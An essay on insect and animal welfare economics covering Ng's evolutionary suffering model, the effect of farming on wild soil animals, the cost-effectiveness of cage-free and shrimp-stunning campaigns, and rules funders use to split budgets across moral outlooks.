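
Yew-Kwang Ng, an economist, tried to go further and show that evolution itself makes suffering exceed enjoyment. His model works as follows:

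1. Animals that breed get enjoyment *E*, and animals that fail get suffering *S*. There are *n* failures for every success.
2. Both feelings use up bodily resources, at a cost of *C_E* for enjoyment and *C_S* for suffering. Each extra unit of resources buys less feeling than the one before.
3. Natural selection favours the largest gap between success and failure that a fixed budget allows. It therefore maximises *E* + *S* while keeping *C_E* + *n* × *C_S* constant.
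4. At the best allocation, *n* times the extra enjoyment from one more unit of resources equals the extra suffering from one more unit.

Suffering is more common than enjoyment and so takes more resources to produce, which is why selection favors less suffering per failure than enjoyment per success. Ng called this "God-made fairness". He still concluded from a diagram that failures would be numerous enough for total suffering to exceed total enjoyment, a result he named the Buddhist Premise.

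The diagram was misleading. Groff and Ng (2019) show in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom* that Ng's assumptions allow either outcome. Suppose that feeling grows as the resources it uses raised to a power *a* between 0 and 1. Then *E* equals *S* multiplied by *n* to the power *a*/(1 − *a*). The table gives the results for 49 failures per success, the fruit fly's ratio.

| Power *a* | One success's enjoyment ÷ one failure's suffering | Total enjoyment ÷ total suffering |
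|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3.7 | 0.07 |
| 1/2 | 49 | 1 |
| 3/4 | about 118,000 | 2,401 |

Returns diminish in all three rows, as Ng required, yet total enjoyment ranges from about a thirteenth of total suffering to 2,400 times total suffering. Under the corrected theorem, suffering exceeds enjoyment if the *square* of the function relating cost to feeling has diminishing returns. For these power functions, that means *a* is below 1/2. Nobody has measured the function in any animal.

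Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic function, because people's perception of stimuli and their reported satisfaction with income roughly follow one. With this function, a higher rate of failure can raise or lower average welfare, and animals with more intense experiences tend towards suffering. If insects feel only faintly, their lives would tend somewhat less towards suffering.

The mistake had spread widely by then. Groff's summary, *How much do wild animals suffer* (Freitas-Groff, 2019), notes that writers on wild animals often cite several sources for the claim that suffering outweighs enjoyment, but all of those sources rely on the 1995 paper. It adds that the correction doesn't show that enjoyment outweighs suffering.

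Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, warns against assuming that animals likely to die young suffer little. Most baby sea turtles die early, but the survivors need their limbs for decades, so selection should make injuries hurt from the start. An adult mayfly lives only a day or two and has much less use for pain. Many insects are probably closer to the mayfly, so this objection is weaker for them than for turtles.

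Gloor's point about hunger applies to insects too. Hunger keeps an animal looking for food, and an animal that stopped minding it would starve, so selection can't weaken the feeling just because it is common. Selection also doesn't reliably remove useless pain, such as the discomfort from an internal parasite the host can't dislodge.

Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from evolution. Losing a limb harms a person far more than one good meal could help. For an animal with hundreds of siblings and a tiny chance of breeding, one meal or one mating may be worth a serious risk of injury. Its rewards might therefore feel much stronger, relative to its pains, than ours do. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a selection process that limited pain would limit pleasure too. This need not follow in Ng's model, where success is rare and selection can therefore make it intensely pleasant. But Bentham's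 Bulldog argues that the adults that breed should then feel much more pleasure than the young, and he sees no evidence that they do.

He would rather judge from behaviour, and says that fish seem to be in intense pain when they die. But that is evidence about dying, and only weak evidence about how the days before it felt. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive wild animal welfare*, conclude that until scientists can measure wild animals' welfare, people can only appeal to intuitions, which can go in either direction. Groff agrees that the evolutionary arguments deserve little weight. The probability that a typical wild insect has a bad life is therefore not far from even, and confidence is lower still for species whose young may feel nothing.

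### How chicken farming changes the number of wild insects

Farmers clear land to grow the grain and soy that chickens eat. These fields hold different numbers of ants, termites and other soil animals than the forest or grassland they replaced. Anyone who gives insects moral weight therefore has to include this side effect when assessing the harm of raising a chicken.

Carl Shulman, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, argued in 2015 that farming's effect on wild insects would matter more than the farmed animals, whether animals are weighted by their number of neurons, its square root or its logarithm. He assumed 100,000 neurons for a typical insect and 200 million for a chicken, which makes one chicken equal to 2,000 insects under the first formula, 45 under the second and fewer than two under the third. He estimated that there were hundreds of thousands of ants and termites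 for each farmed land animal. People who used the square root or the logarithm to compare chickens with cows had mostly not drawn his conclusion, and he thought they needed to revise either their formula or their view of farming.

By newer counts, there are about 5.5 million ants and termites per chicken. If animals are weighted by neuron count and each loses the same share of its welfare range, chicken farming would only have to raise or lower the world's ant and termite population by about 0.04% for the resulting good or harm to match the harm it does to chickens.

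Grilo has since estimated each group's total welfare by multiplying its population by a weight based on neurons and by a guess at how good its members' lives are. For soil animals he guesses −0.25, on a scale where 1 is a fully happy life and 0 a neutral one. The table uses his inputs and shows each total as a multiple of humanity's. "All soil animals" means ants, termites, springtails, mites and nematodes.

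| Neuron exponent | Chickens | Soil ants and termites | All soil animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.40 | −6,750 | −977,000 |
| 1 | −0.02 | −9 | −72 |
| 1.5 | −0.001 | −0.013 | −0.0189 |

From the first row to the last, the total welfare of soil animals falls from about a million times humanity's to a fiftieth of it. Soil animals outweigh chickens in every row. At an exponent of 2, chickens outweigh soil animals, but all the world's chickens together then have only about 0.005% as much welfare as humanity. A formula steep enough to make insects negligible therefore also removes most of the case for chickens.

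The figures for soil animals are negative only because of the guess of −0.25, about which Grilo says he is very uncertain. If soil animals have good lives, the figures become positive. *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?* (Grilo, 2025) applies this to foods from beef to tofu. If farmland supports fewer soil animals than wild land and those animals are better off not existing, then foods that need more land do more good, so beef would be better than chicken and chicken better than beans. If soil animals have good lives, the order reverses.

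Even farming's effect on the number of wild insects is uncertain. Rethink Priorities' *A Database of Near-Term Interventions for Wild Animals* lists biofuel subsidies as a way to reduce invertebrate populations. Grilo replied that the subsidies might just as well increase them.

### Where to stop counting

At an exponent of 0.5, nematodes account for more than 90% of the soil animals' total, although by Grilo's figures each has only about 240 neurons. Microorganisms are even more numerous, with around 10³⁰ bacteria in the world. In *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, Grilo applied two of Rethink Priorities' nine models from 2023 to microorganisms and scored the other seven as zero. He gave bacteria a 0.46% chance of sentience, the square of the 6.8% chance for nematodes. Even so, he estimated that the most that could be gained for bacteria in a year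 was nearly five quadrillion times the most that could be gained for people.

Grilo thinks the true weights of microorganisms are far lower than this, but he still expects effects on them to dominate. He recommended expanding farmland because he suspects soil microorganisms have bad lives, though he put the chance that this would help at roughly 50%.

Fischer replied that his models don't cover organisms with an "extremely low" probability of sentience, and that Rethink Priorities had no money for the separate project needed to form a view on nematodes and microbes. Grilo asked whether "extremely low" meant below 1% or below one in ten billion, and said that the probability that nematodes are sentient might well be over 10%.

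Fischer's limit is reasonable for bacteria and arguable for nematodes, but it doesn't remove the problem for chickens, because Grilo also repeated the calculation with nematodes, mites and springtails set to zero. That leaves ants and termites, which have more neurons than the farmed shrimp that Fischer's book covers. Termites also belong to one of the two insect groups that met six of the eight criteria for pain, the highest score. Ants scored lower, about the same as young flies.

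Using an exponent of 0.19, which roughly matches the weights in Fischer's book, Grilo estimated that campaigns to free hens from cages harm ants and termites, through changes in land use, 20 times as much as they help hens. For campaigns to improve the lives of broilers, the ratio is 321. Presumably people eat less egg and meat when prices rise, so farmers grow less feed, and more ants and termites live what he assumes are bad lives. Rescaling his figures by neuron count gives the other two columns.

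| Harm to ants and termites per unit of good to chickens | Exponent 0.19 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free campaigns | 20 | about 2 | less than 0.1 |
| Broiler campaigns | 321 | 30 to 40 | about 1 |

For cage-free campaigns, the effect on hens is larger once the exponent passes about 0.6. Below that, whether the campaigns do more good than harm depends on whether ants and termites have bad lives. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 55% chance that they do, and that a good ant life would be as good as a bad one is bad. The expected harm is then a tenth of what it would be if the lives were certainly bad. If Grilo's 20 units assume the lives are certainly bad, they shrink to 2, which would still make the campaign harmful overall. At 45%, the 2 units become an extra benefit, and at 50% they disappear.

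Nobody can defend a figure of 55% over one of 45%. *Three necessary pillars for wild animal welfare at scale* (Rowe, 2026) argues that scientists can't yet predict what an intervention would do to wild animals or measure whether it worked. The benefit to a hen that leaves her cage is much easier to observe.

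## What money can do for chickens, shrimp and insects

A donor can't buy a reduction in insect suffering in general. The money pays for something specific, such as a campaign, a machine on a shrimp farm or an experiment, and its value depends on two quantities:

good per dollar = animals helped by the next dollar × gain for each animal

The size of a problem matters only indirectly, because a campaign can reach more animals where farms hold more of them. If nobody knows how to reduce a problem, donors have nothing to fund, however large it is. Beekeepers manage more than a trillion honeybees, and farming cochineal, an insect used to make red dye, causes between 4.6 and 21 trillion deaths. When a reader asked the Animal Welfare Fund why its strategy mentioned neither, the fund replied that it had found no way to help either insect that compared well with its other options.

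The next dollar may also do less than the average one, because campaigners tend to start with the easiest targets.

### Campaigns for cage-free eggs

Animal groups ask food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs by a set date. If a company refuses, they pressure it publicly until it agrees, then publish its progress. A small campaign can affect so many hens because one large buyer's decision changes what many egg farms can sell.

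More than 2,750 companies have made cage-free egg pledges. By July 2025, companies had kept 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024, according to the Humane League, a charity that runs these campaigns (Sarfas 2025, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). That figure is based on 1,147 companies (Food Processing, *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*), so most companies had not yet reached their deadlines. The rate counts every company equally. If the companies that failed buy more eggs on average than the ones that succeeded, fewer than 92% of the hens covered by these pledges have left their cages.

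Many of the remaining pledges fell due in 2025, and the results are mixed. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, September 2026) presents the Humane League's list of American food manufacturers. Hershey, Danone and Campbell's had kept their promises, but Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had missed the deadline and removed the promise from their policies. The supermarket chain Kroger also missed its 2025 target (Humane World for Animals, *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*).

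Nearly half of American laying hens now live without cages, but the campaigns aren't the only cause. Ten American states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, and the EU has banned battery cages since 2012, although it still allows larger "enriched" ones. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* (2026) cautions that such laws may explain part of the rise in pledges. Trade can also undo some of the gains. Caged hens lay roughly 90% of the eggs the EU imports, whole or processed, and the value of those imports rose from about €40 million in 2021 to €336 million in 2025, according to Animal Policy International's *EU Egg Imports* (2026).

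Estimates of the number of hens helped per dollar have fallen over time. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky estimated more than 200, based on the first American successes. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Animal Welfare Observatory*, a recent review of a Spanish group, estimates about eight hens per dollar for the group's cage-free work and 48 chickens per dollar for its broiler work. In Slovenia, a $28,500 grant paid for extra staff during the campaign for a cage ban. The ban covers the 270,000 hens still in cages there, or about nine per dollar if the grant deserves all the credit.

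Some donors doubt that hens gain much from moving out of cages. *animal welfare has an evidence problem* (matthes, 2026), by a former donor to animal charities, cites a study of one American farm where hens in a cage-free aviary died at more than twice the rate of caged hens and had worse foot sores and more damaged keel bones. Pecking by other hens around the vent caused 11.5% of deaths in the aviary and 0.7% in the cages. A 2021 analysis of more than 6,000 flocks found that deaths in aviaries fall as farmers gain experience, and that the difference from cages had disappeared in recent years. matthes checked the underlying data sets and found that most still showed higher mortality without cages.

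Cynthia Schuck, who worked on the 2021 analysis, replied to *animal welfare has an evidence problem*. She wrote that most of the comparisons were between established cage systems and farms that had only recently switched to cage-free housing, and that cage-free farms more often keep brown hens, which die at higher rates in any housing. The American Egg Board paid for the single-farm study. Schuck also argued that mortality is a poor measure of welfare, since the industry is good at keeping sick animals alive and productive.

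The last argument seems right, since confinement can prevent some deaths without making life better. But hens that die of pecking and dehydration die slowly, so their deaths still matter. Cages prevent nesting, perching and foraging every day, while most aviary hens survive to the end of the laying cycle. Moving hens from cages to aviaries therefore probably improves their lives, though perhaps by less than the 25% usually assumed.

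### Stunning shrimp before slaughter

Farmers commonly kill shrimp by leaving them to suffocate or tipping them into ice and water. Electrical stunning first passes a current through the shrimp to make them insensible within moments. Workers then put them in ice, which kills them before they can recover.

The Shrimp Welfare Project, founded in 2021, gives stunners to producers who agree to use them on at least 120 million shrimp a year. It also persuades supermarkets to demand stunned shrimp, and by 2025 seven of the eleven main British shrimp retailers had agreed. According to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Shrimp Welfare Project*, the charity had installed eight machines and signed agreements for 17, which should cover about 3.3 billion shrimp a year. Animal Charity Evaluators estimates that the programme spares about 10,000 shrimp a worse death for each dollar spent.

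The evaluators also converted the benefit into suffering-adjusted days, a unit that weights time in pain by its severity. Stunning averts 48 of these days per dollar, or about seven minutes per shrimp. The charity also runs a smaller programme in India that removes sludge from ponds and gets farmers to stock fewer shrimp. Per dollar, it reaches about a tenth as many animals but averts 729 days, because it improves a shrimp's whole life. The evaluators trust the sludge estimate less because few studies have looked at how sludge affects shrimp.

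Whether stunning works as intended is also uncertain. Only two published studies have tested it on whiteleg shrimp, the farmed species involved, with four to six animals per treatment. In the first, from 2018, shrimp could move again five to ten minutes after a shock, but their hearts never returned to normal. In the second, researchers at the University of Stirling measured activity in the shrimp's brains:

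| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Ice at −2.5 °C | all below 10% of normal brain activity within 4 minutes |
| Ice water at 2.5 to 5 °C | four of five fell below 10%, after 28 minutes |
| Weak shock, then ice at 0 °C | three of six fell below 10% within 30 minutes |
| Strong shock, then ice at 0 °C | all four below 10% within about 3 minutes |

Matthes concluded from these results that a strong shock adds little to very cold ice and that a weak one may make things worse for the shrimp. If farmers use too little ice, stunned shrimp may wake up injured and then suffocate.

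The Shrimp Welfare Project replied that farms in the tropics can rarely keep ice water at −2.5 °C, so the fair comparison is with the 28 minutes. Its staff train farmers to follow the shock with ice, and a Stirling team that visited an Indian farm in April 2026 recommended the same sequence. The charity also relies on field data that it can't publish because producers treat them as trade secrets, so outsiders can't check part of its case.

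On this evidence, stunning probably helps if the machine is strong enough and the shrimp go into ice immediately afterward. If there is an 80% chance that stunning reduces a shrimp's suffering and a 20% chance that it increases it by the same amount, the expected benefit is 60% of what it would be if success were certain. Uncertainty about whether stunning works therefore changes the expected benefit much less than uncertainty about how strongly shrimp can feel.

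### Shrimp against hens

A dollar reaches over a thousand times as many shrimp as hens, but each shrimp gains much less. If stunning spares a shrimp an hour of dying, ten thousand shrimp are spared 417 days in total, while eight hens that each spend two years out of a cage gain 5,840 days. If a shrimp counted for as much as a hen, the two gains would be equal only if an hour of suffocation were about 14 times as bad as an hour of the hardship hens escape by leaving cages. With Rethink Priorities' 2023 median estimates, which give a shrimp less weight than a hen, it would have to be 150 times as bad.

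Vasco Grilo thinks that it is far worse than that. In October 2024, Grilo, in *Cost-effectiveness of Shrimp Welfare Project's Humane Slaughter Initiative*, put stunning at 139 times the value of cage-free campaigns per dollar and 64,300 times that of GiveWell's top charities. He estimated that helping shrimp that would have suffocated does 21 times as much good as helping shrimp that would have died in ice. He has since recalculated the comparison with hens for different neuron exponents:

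| Neuron exponent | Stunning shrimp ÷ cage-free campaigns |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,490 |
| 0.5 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 0.0114 |
| 2 | 0.00023 |

The two are equally good at an exponent of about 0.94. At 0.188, which roughly reproduces the weights in Fischer's book, stunning is about 340 times as good, so someone who trusts those weights should fund stunning first. Someone who weights animals in proportion to their neurons (an exponent of 1) should be nearly indifferent. Exponents from 0.5 to 1.5 are all defensible, and across that range the relative value of the two changes by a factor of more than 2,500.

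Grilo's first estimate for the same shrimp project is 639 DALYs per dollar, about 21,000 times Duffy's risk-neutral estimate of 0.03 per dollar. Grilo and Duffy both started from Rethink Priorities' research on animals. Presumably most of the difference comes from how much weight they give a few minutes of extreme pain.

### A thousand times better than malaria nets, or less than ten?

In 2023 Ariel Simnegar, an effective altruist, argued that campaigns for hens do about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. Simnegar's case doesn't depend on the exact figure. By that estimate, the campaigns would still do about ten times as much good if pleasure and pain made up only 1% of what matters in a human life, or if a unit of human welfare counted for 100 times as much as a unit of hen welfare. To conclude that the charities do more good, someone would have to combine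 such views or hold one of them in a very strong form.

Emily Oehlsen, who led grantmaking for global health and wellbeing at Open Philanthropy, replied that its own estimate of the gap was within one order of magnitude. She listed the main reasons for the difference:

1. The next grant for farmed animals is about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in an earlier analysis of corporate campaigns, because campaigners have already won many of the best opportunities.
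2. Open Philanthropy assumes a narrower welfare range, so the worst states an animal can be in are less bad than in Grilo's analysis.
3. It gives animals lower moral weights than Rethink Priorities does.

Oehlsen declined to publish the weights, but one of her remarks shows how much the second input matters. She calculates that, under the 1,000-fold figure, moving hens out of cages for a total of 0.85 years does as much good as a year of human life. On Rethink Priorities' median for hens and a symmetrical scale, the same benefit takes about 12 hen-years, some 14 times as many. The 1,000-fold figure can fall to roughly four without any strange moral view. A fivefold cut for the next grant leaves 200, a 14-fold cut for a milder view of cages leaves about 14, and lowering the hen's weight from 0.332 to 0.1 leaves roughly four.

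The number of hens per dollar matters just as much. The table uses Karnofsky's old assumptions that each hen's life is 25% better for two years and that GiveWell's charities save a year of human life for $100. The middle row is only an illustration.

| Hens per dollar | Hen counts as much as a person | Rethink Priorities' median, 0.332 | Proportional to neurons, 0.0026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (Karnofsky, 2016) | 10,000 | 3,320 | 26 |
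| 40 (a fifth of that) | 2,000 | 664 | 5 |
| 8 (recent estimate for Spain) | 400 | 133 | 1 |

Critics who prefer neuron counts have still usually found chickens ahead. *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin* (Simnegar, 2024) cites Hamish McDoodles, who considers neurons a better guide than Rethink Priorities' method and puts animal charities about ten times ahead. Carl Shulman, who raised the problem of wild insects, rejects Rethink Priorities' estimates because they hold the human value fixed, but he still favours animal grants over the funder's other near-term grants because so few people fund them. The table suggests that McDoodles's conclusion depends on fairly cheap campaigns, since the hens and the malaria nets come out equal at eight hens per dollar and a weight proportional to neurons.

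Simnegar also noticed that Oehlsen never claimed global health was ahead. "Within one order of magnitude" could mean that spending on hens does eight times as much good per dollar, which would still be a large advantage. Oehlsen considered a gap of that size within the margin of error.

The funder based its lower weights partly on work by Luke Muehlhauser, but his numbers don't clearly support a low weight. When a commenter fitted distributions to his 2018 guesses, the average moral weights for several species were near or above the human level. Muehlhauser had warned that he made the numbers up, and that averaging them raises the two envelopes problem.

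### Options for insects

**Slowing the growth of insect farms.** Opponents of insect farming hope to stop it before it becomes as large as chicken farming. So far, market conditions have held back much of that growth without them. The French company Ynsect has gone into liquidation. Innovafeed, also French, raised €51 million in June 2026 while cutting 60 jobs (FW.MEDIA, *INNOVAFEED lève 51 millions d'euros tout en supprimant 60 postes*, 2026). That month Divaks, a Lithuanian firm that had planned a €67 million plant, went bankrupt because demand failed to grow (15min, *67 mln. eurų vertės vabzdžių baltymų gamyklą planavusi bendrovė „Divaks“ bankrutuoja*).

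The reasons for the slump are commercial. Bambridge-Sutton (2026), in *Insect protein*, blames high capital costs, a mismatch between supply and demand, and consumers' disgust, and asks whether the industry should stick to animal feed. Some investors remain. In August 2026 the Spanish company InsectBiotech raised €7.2 million to expand in Andalusia. One of its founders told Lim (2026), in *'Earlier failures do not invalidate model'*, that the industry's earlier failures show which approaches work.

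The case for funding work against insect farming depends partly on what would replace the insects. Closing insect farms might mean more chickens in sheds if people ate insects instead of chicken, but producers have mostly tried to replace soybean meal, fishmeal and pet food, with little success. Soy farming harms some wild animals, but insect farms also feed crops to their larvae. Pet food comes largely from the by-products of large animals that farmers would slaughter anyway, so replacing it spares few of them. Fishmeal is the hardest case, because nobody knows whether catching fewer wild fish would increase or reduce suffering in the sea. *The Fishfeed Trap* (Urbina, 2026) reports that the livestock industry has yet to find a good substitute for fishmeal.

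Slowing insect farming therefore probably wouldn't lead to many more chickens being farmed, and it would spare large numbers of larvae if their lives are bad. But a donor can only claim credit for preventing farms that would otherwise have opened, and there are fewer of those than there seemed to be when investors were keener.

**Welfare standards on insect farms.** Companies that keep farming insects could reduce crowding or kill larvae faster. Rethink Priorities works on standards with companies, but this work is much less advanced than that on shrimp, where supermarkets have set deadlines. Standard-setters also lack the experiments on larvae that would show which conditions matter. The evidence from hens offers little guidance. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, which reviews research on corporate campaigns, says it is uncertain how far the results apply to other animals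 and regions.

**Less painful pesticides.** Brian Tomasik has estimated that paying farmers to switch insecticides could give 250,000 insects a less painful death per dollar. That is 25 times as many animals per dollar as shrimp stunning helps. Farmers would switch from growth regulators, pathogens and parasites to nerve poisons, which the entomologist Jeff Lockwood tentatively ranks as less painful. If each animal gained the same share of its welfare range, the subsidy would do about ten times as much good per dollar as shrimp stunning, based on Rethink Priorities' median welfare ranges for shrimp and black soldier flies.

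But nobody has run such a programme or measured how much less a nerve poison hurts. Nerve poisons also kill more kinds of insect, so the switch would change how many hatch the following season, with unknown effects on total welfare. Tomasik himself has worried that a public campaign would look like opposition to pesticides in general. If it led farmers to spray less, more insects could live bad lives.

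Basic research is the one option that doesn't require a donor to know already whether insects suffer. The Arthropoda Foundation makes grants for it, and the Wild Animal Initiative had awarded $460,000 to projects on invertebrates by November 2025, according to *prioritise soil animals over farmed invertebrates*. Its list of grantees included no project on ants, termites, mites or nematodes.

Research has achieved more for insects than the other options, since experiments on bees, crickets and ants moved the debate away from the old view that insects feel nothing. But research helps animals only if funders act on it. Suppose a $500,000 set of experiments on larvae has a one-in-ten chance of redirecting $5 million to projects that do twice as much good. The expected gain equals $500,000 of ordinary grants, so the research breaks even. It would be worth more than it costs if more money depended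 on the answer, but it would be wasted if funders ignored an unwelcome result.

### What the Animal Welfare Fund pays for

The Animal Welfare Fund has tried to back early work on neglected species. In 2025 it gave $290,000 to the International Council for Animal Welfare to start the first confrontational campaigns for shrimp. Within ten months six European retailers, including Waitrose and Morrisons, had agreed to require stunning and to stop buying from farms that cut off the eyestalks of breeding females. The Shrimp Welfare Project probably counts some of these pledges too, so adding the two groups' results would count some shrimp twice.

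EA Funds' *July to December 2025* (2026) lists the next round of grants, which the fund paid out on 1 January 2026. The table shows the invertebrate grants, with the cage-free grants for comparison.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | a programme lead and a flexible budget for shrimp, insects and wild animals | $214,678 |
| International Council for Animal Welfare (a partner funder pays) | shrimp campaigns in 2026 | $148,000 |
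| Crustacean Compassion | British law and company policy on crabs, lobsters and prawns | $137,000 |
| Four cage-free projects | Indonesia, Pakistan, Peru and one private grant | $145,000 |

The first and third grants make up 37% of the $944,428 that the fund itself had paid out, more than twice the share for cage-free work. None of the grants is for insects alone. The largest covers insects, shrimp and wild animals, and pays for someone to coordinate the work and respond to new opportunities.

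Crustacean Compassion shows what such a grant can do once scientists and lawmakers accept that an animal is sentient. The group helped get crabs and their relatives covered by the 2022 Sentience Act, and now wants binding slaughter rules that would end live boiling. Its annual ranking covers companies that sell 90% of the crustaceans in British shops, and more than two thirds of those companies have adopted their first welfare policies. Insect advocates have no such law and no comparable group of retailers to press.

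For 2026 the fund set a target of at least $20 million, more than three times what it expected to give in 2025. When it published the plan, it had commitments for about $8.4 million.

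## How funders divide money when they disagree about animals

The Animal Welfare Fund can take it for granted that animals matter. A funder whose staff and donors disagree about that needs some way to split its budget between people, hens and insects. Effective altruists have discussed four:

1. **Highest expected value.** Average each project's value over the rival moral outlooks, weighted by the credence in each, and fund the best one.
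2. **Equal last dollars.** Use the same averages, but move money between causes until the last dollar does as much good in one as in any other.
3. **Worldview diversification.** Give each plausible outlook a budget and spend it on whatever that outlook favours.
4. **A moral parliament.** Imagine delegates for each outlook, with votes in proportion to credence, and let them bargain.

A hypothetical example shows how much the results can differ. A funder has 100 units of money to spend on malaria nets, campaigns to help caged hens or work on insect farms. Its staff give 40% credence to a view that counts only people, 35% to one that also counts vertebrates, and 25% to one that counts insects as well. The table shows how much good the same sum does in each project, relative to 1 for nets.

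| Outlook | Credence | Nets | Hens | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 40% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertebrates too | 35% | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Insects too | 25% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Weighted average | | 1 | 6 | 25 |

### Funding the best average

Insects have the highest average, so a funder that maximizes expected value gives them all 100 units, even though its staff think there is a 75% chance that insects don't count. Insects would still receive everything if the credence in the insect outlook fell to 4% and the difference went to the people-only outlook. But if the insect project did 20 times, rather than 100 times, as much good as the nets, its average would be 5, and all the money would go to hens.

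A funder could reasonably accept such swings. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, points out that investors diversify partly because they can go bankrupt. A charitable funder suffers no special penalty for achieving nothing, so it can fund long shots. He also sees no reason for someone who gives $100 a year, or even $100,000, to diversify.

The rule doesn't settle the disagreement by itself, because the two envelopes problem makes its result depend heavily on the choice of unit. In the discussion under Emily Oehlsen's reply to critics of Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman argued that Rethink Priorities had largely fixed its conclusions in advance by holding the value assigned to humans constant. Its researchers answered that they didn't want an unlikely hypothesis to decide everything just because it posits the biggest difference between species.

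### Equalising the last dollar

A large funder changes what the next dollar can do, because it uses up the best projects. Karnofsky guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare, beyond a certain point, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. If that held at every scale, a cause's last dollar would do a fifth as much good each time its budget grew tenfold. The funder should then divide its money in proportion to

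(average good)^1.43

For nets, hens and insects, that gives 1 : 13 : 100. Insects receive 88 units, hens 11 and nets 1.

This is still expected-value reasoning that accounts for the limits of each cause. It keeps a cause from suddenly going from the whole budget to none of it, but a change in moral weights still moves most of the money. The guess about returns also doesn't fit every cause. Karnofsky thought cash transfers to poor people could absorb far more money with little loss in effectiveness.

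### Giving each outlook a budget

Karnofsky originally defined worldview diversification as "putting significant resources behind each worldview that we find highly plausible". He stressed that this doesn't require equal shares, and he gave no formula. If a funder divides 100 units among three worldviews and gives 25% credence to the one that favors insects, insects receive 25 units when budgets follow credence and 33 when budgets are equal. A funder that doesn't consider a 25% worldview "highly plausible" could give them nothing.

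One of his arguments relies only on expected value. Suppose a funder finds ten outlooks plausible, and one of them leads to projects five times as good as the others. Suppose also that giving an outlook ten times the money does only twice the good. Putting everything into the best outlook then achieves 10 units of good, while spreading the money evenly achieves 14, with 5 from the best outlook and 9 from the rest. Unreliable estimates strengthen the case for spreading. If one of the ten is actually worth 1,000 units and another nothing, but the funder doesn't know which, spreading the money achieves about 1,011 units on average and concentrating it about 208.

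But in the basic example, the argument fails once the best outlook's projects are more than nine times as good as the others'. Karnofsky concedes that a difference of several orders of magnitude probably outweighs diminishing returns, and the dispute about insects involves differences of that size.

Karnofsky's other main argument is that people with different values, who don't yet know which of them will be rich, might agree that whoever ends up with the money will fund everyone's favourite causes up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would then achieve about half as much by their own standards, while everyone else would achieve far more. This argument doesn't require comparing outlooks, so it is the better one when nobody can put people and insects on one scale. But hens and insects aren't parties to the deal, so they benefit only as far as some of the people care about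 them. He notes in a footnote that the analysis could in theory include the value systems of animals.

Because returns diminish, each side gives up relatively little in such a deal. On Karnofsky's guess about returns, 25 units do about two thirds as much for insects as 100 would. Hens get nearly three quarters of the benefit the whole budget could bring them, and people get about three quarters. These fractions depend on the guess about returns, but not on how much a bee's pain matters. If returns didn't diminish, 25 units would do a quarter as much as 100.

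The result also depends on how the funder lists the outlooks. In 2018 Open Philanthropy divided the views it took seriously into a long-termist one, a human-centric one that gives animals no weight, and an animal-inclusive one that gives most relevant fish, birds and mammals at least 1% of a person's weight. Insects had no outlook of their own. In the invented example, merging the two animal outlooks gives them a single budget of 60. If its manager follows the likelier outlook, hens receive all 60. If the manager divides the money so that the last dollar spent on hens and the last spent on insects are equally valuable, insects receive 53. Merging the outlooks moves the disagreement about insects inside the animal budget, where outsiders are less likely to notice it.

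### Letting delegates bargain

Brian Tomasik preferred a parliament to averaging over moral theories. In the invented case, the three groups of delegates have 40, 35 and 25 votes, so any two form a majority. Delegates for people and vertebrates could vote together to give insects nothing, and delegates for vertebrates and insects could vote to give nets nothing. Voting alone gives no stable answer, so the delegates need to bargain.

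A standard solution, from the mathematician John Nash, chooses the split that maximises

G(people)^0.40 × G(vertebrates)^0.35 × G(insects)^0.25

where each G is the total good the budget does according to that outlook. It assumes that nobody receives anything if the talks fail. With the same diminishing returns as before, nets receive 44 units, hens 34 and insects 22. Insects get slightly less than 25 because their delegates also care about hens and people, so they lose less when money goes elsewhere. If failed talks would instead leave each group to spend its own share, insects keep 25, because no other split would suit all three groups.

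Bargaining matters more when circumstances change. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan includes an example of a deal between long-termist and near-termist outlooks, in which long-termist work gets more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing turns out to be high and less if it turns out to be low. Delegates could make a similar deal to give insect work more money if experiments on larvae find good evidence of pain and less if they don't. Both groups might accept, because each expects to gain in the cases where money matters most to it.

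### How steady the advice is

The figure of 100 for insects was an example. The next table shows how many units insects receive if the true figure, on the outlook that counts them, is between 1 and 1,000.

| Rule | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal last dollars | 1 | 21 | 88 | over 99 |
| Worldview diversification, by credence | 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
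| Moral parliament, with Nash's solution | 1 | 9 | 22 | 25 |

Diversification gives almost the same answer from 10 to 1,000, and the parliament's answer is nearly as stable from 100 upward. At 1, even someone who gives insects moral weight would rather spend the money on hens.

Under diversification and the parliament, the amount insects receive depends mainly on credence. Cutting the credence in the insect outlook from 25% to 4% leaves insects with about 4 units under diversification and 3 in the parliament, compared with 100 under expected value and 48 under equal last dollars. Nobody can prove that 25% is a better figure than 15%, but an error of that size misallocates about ten units, whereas a tenfold error in a moral weight can misallocate the whole budget.

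Stability has limited value, since a rule that always gave insects a third of the money would be stable but would ignore all the evidence. If insects suffer as Adelstein thinks they may, a funder that caps them at 25 is making a serious mistake, though a smaller one than giving them nothing. Diversification and a parliament let people who disagree act together without settling whether insects matter, but the process is open only if the funder publishes its credences.

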